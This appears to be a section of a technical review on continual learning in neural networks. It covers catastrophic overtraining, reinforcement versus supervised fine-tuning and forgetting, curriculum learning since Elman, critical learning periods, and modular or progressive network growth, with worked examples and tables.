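How long a model is pre-trained can also affect how much it forgets during fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, saved at different points in pre-training. The model kept improving until pre-training ended at 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning on conversations, the final version was up to 3% worse at following instructions than the version from 2.3 trillion tokens, and about 2% worse on standard tests of reasoning and knowledge. The researchers called this "catastrophic overtraining" and didn't find it in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, at least up to 3 trillion tokens.

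To find the cause, they trained much smaller models on between 4 and 128 billion tokens and added random noise to the finished weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer. At first, the benefit of extra training outweighed this growing sensitivity, but beyond some point it no longer did.

A simple linear model shows how this can happen. It learns features one by one, starting with the strongest. If a feature has strength σ, learning it changes the loss after noise by at least

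(2dγ² − σ)σ

where d is the width of the layer and γ the strength of the noise. Suppose that 2dγ² is 1. Learning a feature of strength 2 can lower the loss by up to 2, but learning one of strength 0.5 raises it by at least 0.25. Every feature gives the noise something more to damage, and the weak features learned late in training aren't worth that cost.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute much of a model's fragility to learning rate decay. As the rate falls, the model can settle into a sharper region of the loss, where a small change to the weights has a larger effect. In two models whose rate stayed constant for most of pre-training, sensitivity to noise was flat until the rate began to fall, then rose steeply. In one of them, SmolLM3-3B, forgetting after fine-tuning increased at the same point.

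This evidence is correlational, as Rofin and colleagues acknowledge. Decay also doesn't fully explain the results of Springer and colleagues, whose small models became more fragile with longer training even though the learning rate fell to zero in all of them. But longer runs also spent more steps at low rates, so these experiments don't cleanly separate the effect of decay from that of longer training. If decay is an important cause, keeping the rate high until the model is finished would make later updates safer, which is another argument for the constant schedules that Ibrahim and colleagues proposed.

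When Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter models to the same loss on new data, the models with lower learning rates kept more of their general abilities. Doubling the step size rotated a model's representations about twice as far but reduced the loss by less than twice as much, so smaller steps reached the same loss while changing the representations less. The recommendation is to use the lowest learning rate that still gives good results on the new task.

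### Learning from the model's own answers

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce answers that somebody supplies. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call these self-generated answers on-policy data because they come from the model in its current state.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *Retaining by Doing*, using models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The supplied answers came from a larger model. The table shows results, in percentage points, for the two largest models they trained. A negative loss is an improvement.

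| Model | New task | Gain, supervised | Gain, reinforcement | Loss on other tasks, supervised | Loss on other tasks, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Following instructions | 25.2 | 18.4 | 27.8 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B | General knowledge | 11.1 | 14.6 | 38.5 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B | Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 60.4 | 36.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B | Following instructions | 24.2 | 17.0 | 5.6 | 0.2 |
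| Qwen 7B | General knowledge | 9.4 | 8.4 | 14.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B | Arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found the same difference in a 3-billion-parameter language model and a robot-control model. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best results, so a badly chosen learning rate is unlikely to explain the gap.

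Their explanation is that reinforcement learning finds solutions close to the original model. They measured distance with the KL divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y))

where p and q are two models' probabilities for each possible answer y. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to one correct answer, 0.1 to another correct answer and 0.3 to a wrong one. Reinforcement learning can remove the wrong answer and scale up the other two, to 0.86 and 0.14. The divergence of the new model from the old is then log(1/0.7), or 0.36. If a supervisor always supplies the second correct answer, the divergence is log(1/0.1), or 2.30. Both models now answer correctly every time, but the second has changed much more.

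Shenfeld and colleagues tested this idea on a small network that had to label an image of a digit with any digit of the same parity (odd or even). Divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, and the size of the weight changes for at most 58%. Supervised training on the correct labels closest to the network's original predictions caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is strong evidence that what the small network learned to output mattered more than the training algorithm. In the language models, divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

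Reinforcement learning often explicitly penalizes moving away from the original model, but this penalty doesn't explain the result. Shenfeld and colleagues didn't use one, and when Chen and colleagues removed theirs, forgetting stayed about the same in all but one of their comparisons. Supervised training on correct answers collected once from the original model still caused severe forgetting, but it caused little or none when they collected new answers at the start of each pass through the data. This takes less compute than full reinforcement learning, which needs new answers at every step.

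Another approach, self-distillation, doesn't use scores. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) describes a method in which one copy of the model sees a demonstration and guides a second copy, which generates its own attempts. The second copy learns from the demonstration while training on its own output.

### Where the distance explanation fails

Later tests have weakened the claim that divergence on the new task predicts forgetting. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52, meaning that divergence accounted for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. After general-knowledge training, one small Qwen model forgot slightly more when it learned from its own original answers than when it learned from supplied ones, even though its divergence was lower (3.0 versus 9.2). *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found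 a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, though each correlation came from only six results.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, explain why divergence on the new task can fail as a measure of forgetting. Forgetting is a change in behaviour on old tasks, and divergence on the new task reveals that change only if the tasks are similar. For example, a model trained on chemistry could answer chemistry questions in a completely new way and everything else as before, giving a large divergence without any forgetting. Luo and colleagues proved that divergence on the old tasks limits how much performance on those tasks can fall, but measuring it requires data from those tasks.

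Luo and colleagues also questioned whether reinforcement learning protects old abilities at all. Earlier tests often used datasets several years older than the model, which may have seen similar material in pre-training. They instead trained models that handle both images and text on a sequence of five tasks released in 2025, including navigation, geometry and financial charts. Reinforcement learning caused substantial forgetting here too, and adding a penalty on divergence, measured on the current task, slowed new learning without preventing the forgetting. Their remedy protects the weights that moved most during earlier tasks, much as elastic weight consolidation protects important weights.

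*Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that robot-control models forgot little when they combined reinforcement learning, a large pre-trained model and LoRA. Removing any one of the three caused catastrophic forgetting. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting once the new behaviour was far from anything the model already did. Training on a model's own answers therefore seems to help most when the model can already produce some good ones, and replay is the safer choice for very unfamiliar tasks.

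### Erased or hard to elicit?

A lower test score doesn't prove that a model has lost an ability. Before training on arithmetic puzzles, the Llama 8B model in Chen and colleagues' study won 41.6% of comparisons with GPT-4 in a conversation test. After supervised training on the puzzles, it won none, and after reinforcement learning it won 42.0%. Two passes through about 10,000 puzzles seem unlikely to have erased everything the model knew about conversation. It may instead have learned to treat every request as a puzzle.

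Chen and colleagues cite three other studies that support this interpretation. Kotha and colleagues (2024) proposed that a fine-tuned model sometimes misidentifies the task a prompt requires, and that a carefully chosen prompt can recover the old ability. In the other two studies, forgotten behaviours or abilities returned after a little retraining.

If a model relearns a lost ability quickly, that is good evidence that something survived, but only in comparison with a suitable control. A large model may learn a new skill quickly just because it already has related ones. The best control would be a model with the same general training that never learned the ability. If the model that lost the ability relearns it much faster than the control learns it, its weights must still hold something useful. Recovery should be fast if later layers are only misreading the old features, and probably slower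 if those features have lost capacity. Most experiments on schedules measure only how far performance falls, so they can't distinguish these two explanations.

The same uncertainty applies to safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Chen and colleagues cite research finding that ordinary fine-tuning often weakens this training unintentionally. Two of their own tests of old abilities measured safety, so the smaller average losses after reinforcement learning partly reflect better retention of safe behaviour. Replay should help for the same reason it helps with other abilities, if the replayed material includes examples of safe behaviour, which are rare in general web text.

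Safety training can also leave the behaviour it targets intact but hard to elicit. In one of the studies of fast return, a little retraining brought back toxic language in a model that had been trained to avoid it.

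## Does developing a network in stages help it keep what it learned?

A network can develop in stages if its training data progress from simple to complex, or if the network itself grows. Staging could make learning easier, make the network more modular or protect earlier abilities, and each claim needs separate evidence. Starting with simple data sometimes speeds up learning, but the advantage tends to shrink by the end of training. Gradual growth has made some small networks more modular. Some growing networks forget nothing they learned earlier, but they achieve this by freezing their old units.

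### Starting small

The best-known argument for staging is in Elman's *Learning and development in neural networks* (1993). Elman trained a recurrent network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial language, such as "boys who chase dogs see girls". To predict "see" rather than "sees", the network has to retain "boys" through the clause "who chase dogs".

When the network trained on the full language from the beginning, it failed even on the sentences in its training data. It succeeded when Elman divided the training into five phases of 10,000 sentences. The first phase had only simple sentences, and the share of sentences with relative clauses then rose to 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. After this phased training, the network also did well on new sentences.

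Children hear complex sentences from the start, so Elman also tried limiting the network instead of the data. He used the full language throughout but erased the network's memory of earlier words after every third or fourth word. He then lengthened the interval between erasures in stages until the memory was unrestricted. The first phase needed 12 passes through the data, compared with five when he staged the data, but the network ended up performing just as well. A short memory probably has much the same effect as simple sentences, because the network can learn only from patterns that fit between erasures.

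Elman didn't think starting small was always best. He noted that on some problems, a network that sees only part of the data learns the wrong generalization and gets stuck with it.

### Why Rohde and Plaut found no advantage

Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, trained similar networks on six versions of nearly the same grammar. One version, like Elman's, had only grammatical rules. The others added rules about meaning, such as that only people can walk something else, and that it must be a dog. Half of the networks started with simple sentences, while the other half trained from the start on sentences of which 75% were complex. Both groups made 26 passes through 10,000 sentences.

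Starting small didn't improve results on any of the six versions, and it particularly hindered learning on the version most like Elman's. The networks that started with complex material were nearly perfect on sentences with up to one relative clause and did quite well on sentences with two.

The two studies used very different training settings:

| Setting | Elman | Rohde and Plaut |
|---|---|---|
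| Range of initial weights | −0.001 to 0.001 | −1 to 1 |
| Learning rate | 0.1, later 0.06 | 0.004, later 0.0003 |
| Momentum (how much of the last step carries over into the next) | None | 0.9 |
| Outputs | Calculated separately for each word | Probabilities that add up to 1 |
| Error measure | Squared error | Divergence between probabilities |

The initial weights could matter a great deal. A recurrent network retains information about a word through the word's effect on its hidden units, which feed back into themselves at the next step. With 70 hidden units and weights as small as Elman's, that effect shrinks to roughly 1/800 of its size with every further word, so the untrained network has almost no memory and training provides little signal about distant words. With weights as large as Rohde and Plaut's, much of the effect survives each step. But Elman reported that his network also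 failed with other ranges of initial weights and other learning rates, so the initial weights may not be the whole explanation.

Rohde and Plaut argue that recurrent networks learn simple regularities before complex ones on their own, so nobody has to arrange the data for them. They returned to the subject in *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence* (1999), which also addresses E. Mark Gold's proof that a learner who hears only correct sentences, in an arbitrary order, can't learn most interesting classes of languages. Rohde and Plaut reply that the proof doesn't apply if some sentences are reliably more likely than others. A learner that predicts the next word can then learn from expected words that don't appear.

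Elman's results show that staging can help a network succeed where it would otherwise fail, but Rohde and Plaut's show that a better-configured network may not need staging. Neither study was designed to test whether staging prevents forgetting. Elman's second, third and fourth phases still contained 75%, 50% and 25% simple sentences, which is a form of replay.

### Curricula for language models

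Recent work has mostly tested the part of Elman's idea that concerns data, now called curriculum learning. In *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025), models with 500 million parameters trained on the same 10 billion tokens, either in random order or sorted from easy to hard by one of six measures. With most measures, models learned faster at first from the sorted data, but by the end the advantage was slight or gone. Sorting by perplexity, which is high for text that a language model predicts badly, gave strong early gains followed by a noticeable drop, possibly because the text left until last was often noisy as well as difficult.

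*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) tracked the training of models with 14 to 410 million parameters over 300 billion tokens, with the data either in random order or arranged by one of three curricula based on linguistic measures. The models went through the same broad phases of learning under all four orderings. The curricula changed which text a model was trained on during each phase, and they affected training stability mainly in smaller models. This fits Rohde and Plaut's view that networks progress from simple to complex patterns on their own.

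The definition of "simple" also matters. *Beyond Shallow Heuristics* (2025) used text that people had labelled as simple language. Adding this text to the training data didn't improve the model overall, but training on it before everyday language did, with the largest gains on simple language. The reverse order hurt performance. Curricula that introduced harder text as the model's competence grew did no better than random order. The gains on simple language weakly suggest that later training didn't erase the early material, though the two kinds of text are so similar that we wouldn't expect severe forgetting.

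*Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) reports that curricula also brought no consistent benefit in earlier studies of models trained on roughly as much language as a child encounters. In its own experiments, transformers learned language better when given a limited memory. But the limit stayed the same throughout training, so the benefit can't have come from a memory that started small and grew.

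### Critical periods

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) found in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* that a network doesn't always recover from a bad start, even if the order of training usually makes little difference to the final result. They trained image classifiers on small photographs from CIFAR-10, which they blurred at first by shrinking them from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarging them again. After removing the blur, they trained every network for another 160 epochs (passes through the data), the same number they used for a network trained only on unblurred images.

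When the training images were blurred for longer than the first 40 to 60 epochs, the networks never fully recovered, and their final error was up to three times as high as normal. To find the most sensitive period, Achille and colleagues blurred the images for 40 epochs, starting at different times. The damage was greatest when the blur began at around epoch 30, and a late blur had little or no effect. They compare this with critical periods in animals, such as the early weeks when a kitten needs to use both eyes to develop normal vision.

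Other early disruptions were much less harmful. Networks recovered quickly after training on upside-down images or with shuffled labels. Replacing the images with random noise did less damage than blurring them, although noise contains no information about the photographs. Achille and colleagues suggest that blurring does more damage because the network learns from blurred images that fine detail doesn't exist, whereas it learns nothing from noise.

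The effect also appeared with other network designs, a constant learning rate and a different optimization method, so it doesn't depend on one set-up. It was stronger in deeper networks. To explain it, Achille and colleagues tracked the Fisher information, which is also the measure of a weight's importance in elastic weight consolidation. The total rose quickly early in training and then fell, and the networks were most sensitive to blur when it was high. The middle layers had the strongest connections in normal training, but the last layer did in training on blurred images. If the blur ended early, the strong connections shifted back to the middle layers, but if it ended late, their distribution hardly changed. This explanation is plausible, though the match between Fisher information and sensitivity is a correlation.

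*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (Kleinman and colleagues, 2023) shows that critical periods can occur without non-linear units. They depend on the depth of the network and the structure of the data, and they involve competition between sources of information.

A small example shows how depth can make such competition permanent. Suppose two sources, like a pair of eyes, carry the same signal, and a network must add their contributions to get an output of 1. Both contributions start at 0.01. We train with the second source blocked until the first contributes 0.5, then unblock the second and keep training until the output is correct.

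| Network | First source | Second source |
|---|---|---|
| One weight for each source | 0.745 | 0.255 |
| Two weights in a row for each source | 0.98 | 0.02 |

With one weight per source, the two contributions grow at the same rate once both are available, so each supplies half of the remaining 0.49. With two weights in a row, the gradient for each weight is multiplied by the other weight, so a contribution grows in proportion to its current size. The first contribution therefore remains 50 times as large as the second, as it was when the block ended. Training stops when the output reaches 1, which leaves the second source with almost no influence. Without the block, each source would have contributed 0.5.

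Structure that forms early can also persist and help the network. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) presents a way to find when critical periods occur, so that developers can use compute-intensive training techniques early and drop them afterwards. This saved significant computation across several benchmarks and network designs.

A network can be too rigid, as critical periods suggest, and also too changeable, as catastrophic forgetting suggests, because an early bias can outlast the ability that came with it. When Ramasesh and colleagues taught image classifiers a second task, the layers nearest the output changed most. A network could therefore lose its old answers because its last layers have changed, while its earlier layers still process images as they first learned to.

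These findings also complicate the case for starting small. Elman limited his network's memory and Achille and colleagues blurred their images, so both hid part of the input early in training, but the limited memory helped while the blur did lasting harm. This may be because agreement between neighbouring words follows the same rule in long sentences as in short ones, so what Elman's network learned first remained useful. A classifier trained on blurred photographs learns to rely on broad shapes and ignore detail, which works poorly on sharp photographs. The classifiers recovered well if the blur ended soon enough, so the length of the restriction also matters.

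### Growing connections and modularity

The network itself can also develop in stages. Wu and Gu (2024), in *Emergence of Modular Structure in the Recurrent Neural Network During Incremental Multi-task Learning*, trained recurrent networks with 84 hidden units on 20 cognitive tasks. Some networks started with no connections between these units and gained 10 every 500 batches of training, up to 800, or about 11% of the possible connections. The others had all 800 from the start.

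The growing networks became more modular than the fixed ones whether new connections were random, favoured nearby units or combined the two rules. Since both kinds of network ended with the same number of connections, sparse wiring alone doesn't explain the difference. In a separate experiment without growth, networks with 16 or 25 units were more modular when they had more tasks to learn, but networks with 64 units were not. A growing network is also short of connections for much of its training, so scarcity may partly explain why growth increases modularity.

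In a growing network, the oldest connections have had far more training than the newest, and the resulting unevenness in the weights could by itself raise the modularity score. Wu and Gu report no control for this, such as the shuffled weights that Filan and colleagues used. They also measured only structural modularity.

A later study by Wu's team, *Task-structured Modularity Emerges in Artificial Networks and Aligns with Brain Architecture* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2026), staged the tasks instead. Networks that learned several tasks at once were more modular than those that learned one, especially when the tasks exceeded what the network could represent. Networks that received the tasks incrementally were the most modular, and they continued to perform better when the researchers removed selected connections. Removing connections tests resistance to damage, not whether a network remembers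 an old task after training on a new one.

Shi, Ouyang and Qian also found that learned wiring could be useful without the learned weights. They kept the pattern of connections, reset the weights to random values and trained the network again. The modular pattern improved learning, particularly in networks with little capacity. The wiring left by one stage can therefore make later learning easier even when the weights are lost.

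### Fractured and entangled representations

Staged development might also lead a network to reuse what it has learned instead of relearning it for every context. Kumar, Clune and colleagues argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) that conventional gradient descent tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured if the network has several separate mechanisms when one would be enough, like the two adders that Csordás and colleagues found. It is entangled if abilities that should be independent affect one another. For example, changing the hair colour in a generated picture might also change the leaves in the background.

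Their main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. Visitors saw 15 images at a time and picked the ones they liked as parents of the next generation. Each image came from a small network that took the coordinates of a pixel and returned its colour. An evolutionary algorithm changed the weights and added units and connections, so the networks grew more complex over the generations. The process was open-ended, with no fixed target. A user could start with an egg, notice that a descendant looked like a teapot and continue from there.

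One of these networks draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged it into ordinary layers without changing what it computed, then gave the same architecture new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same picture. The two pictures looked identical, but the networks were very different inside. Each unit has an activation for every pixel, so the researchers could display its activity as an image. In the evolved network, symmetrical patterns appeared in early layers and persisted, and separate units corresponded to the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the two sides of the skull didn't become symmetrical until the output.

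The researchers also varied single weights. In the evolved network, changing some weights altered the height of the mouth or made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing any of the weights they tried distorted the picture in meaningless ways. They considered whether the trained network might have the same clean features along rotated directions, which would make it misleading to look at single units and weights. The difference still appeared in tests that didn't depend on the choice of directions, and in networks that used only ReLU units.

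The skull example shows that networks with identical behaviour can have very different internal structure, but it is much weaker evidence about large language models. The training data covered every pixel of the picture, so the network never had to handle a new input. Nothing in the training favoured symmetry, because drawing each half of the skull separately gave just as low a loss. A language model has to predict text it has never seen, so learning general rules helps it more.

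The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of open-ended search. Unlike the trained network, the evolved one grew from a simpler network, changed through mutation and had ancestors that people chose. Those people may have favoured families of images that varied in attractive ways, and such families are likely to come from networks with orderly controls. Kumar and colleagues don't claim that Picbreeder's method is better in general. They expect that evolution with a single fixed goal would often cause the same problem, and that other ways of using gradient descent might avoid it.

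For language models, Kumar and colleagues cite a failure by GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. It correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in three out of three trials, but three times gave ten as the total for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. They conclude that it used different procedures for different objects. But a model with a single adding procedure would also fail if it read the numbers less accurately in sentences about animals. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that such errors can disappear in larger models, but argue that the underlying fracture may remain. If so, researchers can't tell from correct answers whether a model uses one procedure or several, and need to look inside it. Han and colleagues found that arithmetic tasks in different formats share units, which suggests at least some reuse, though shared units don't prove a shared procedure.

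Kumar and colleagues also expect fractured representations to make continual learning harder. If a model has one mechanism for arithmetic in calculus and another for arithmetic in physics, improving the first won't help the second. That is a failure of transfer, which doesn't imply forgetting, and having separate copies could even protect one when the other changes. Entanglement is the more likely cause of forgetting, because changing one ability disturbs another. Training both skull networks on a related picture and then returning to the original would show whether the evolved one learns and remembers better.

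### Adding units and freezing the old ones

Adding units to a network for each new task can prevent forgetting completely if training never changes the old units. Progressive networks, which Andrei Rusu and colleagues introduced in 2016, learn the first task with one column of units, whose weights are then frozen. Each new task gets a new column, which receives the input and can also use features from the hidden layers of all earlier columns. No connections run from new columns to old ones, so the old outputs stay the same, but this also means that old tasks can't benefit from anything learned later.

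The drawback is that the network becomes large. If all the columns are equally wide, the tenth needs ten times as many weights between neighbouring layers as the first, because it takes input from all ten columns, including itself. Ten tasks together need 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 times as many weights as one task, unless the designers compress the connections between columns. As with gating, somebody or something also has to identify the current task to choose the right column.

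Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Growth of Hierarchical Networks*, combined growth with a curriculum. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) uses the same design and describes it in more detail. A module of 20 to 80 units first learns to report whether a sequence of two binary digits contains an odd number of ones. When its accuracy passes 98%, the training procedure fixes its input and internal connections and copies them into a new module, which works on sequences of three digits while the old module continues to handle two. The new module also receives signals from the old one, which could make its task much easier because it would only have to combine the old module's answer with one more digit. For example, if the first two digits contain an odd number of ones and the third digit is a one, the total is even.

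Hamidi and colleagues found that modular networks trained this way learned faster than equivalent networks without modules, generalized better and resisted some kinds of disturbance. They performed well even when only the connections between modules were trained. But each task in this sequence contains the previous one, which is the ideal case for reuse. A module for counting ones would be much less useful for an unrelated task, such as translating French.

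*Continual learning of multiple cognitive functions with a brain-inspired temporal development mechanism* describes a design that adds modules and connects them to old ones, but also prunes trained local connections. Pruning could limit the network's growth, but removing a connection can change an old output, so the design loses the guarantee that comes with frozen weights.

In progressive networks, freezing the old weights protects earlier tasks, and gradual growth only supplies new units when they are needed. A network that had all its units from the start could protect old tasks equally well if training froze the weights used for them and units trained later sent nothing back to those trained earlier. Wu and Gu's networks grew without freezing, but they trained on randomly mixed tasks, so they had little opportunity to forget. To test whether growth itself protects earlier abilities, researchers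 would have to train growing networks on tasks in sequence, with and without freezing, and compare them with networks that were full-sized from the start.
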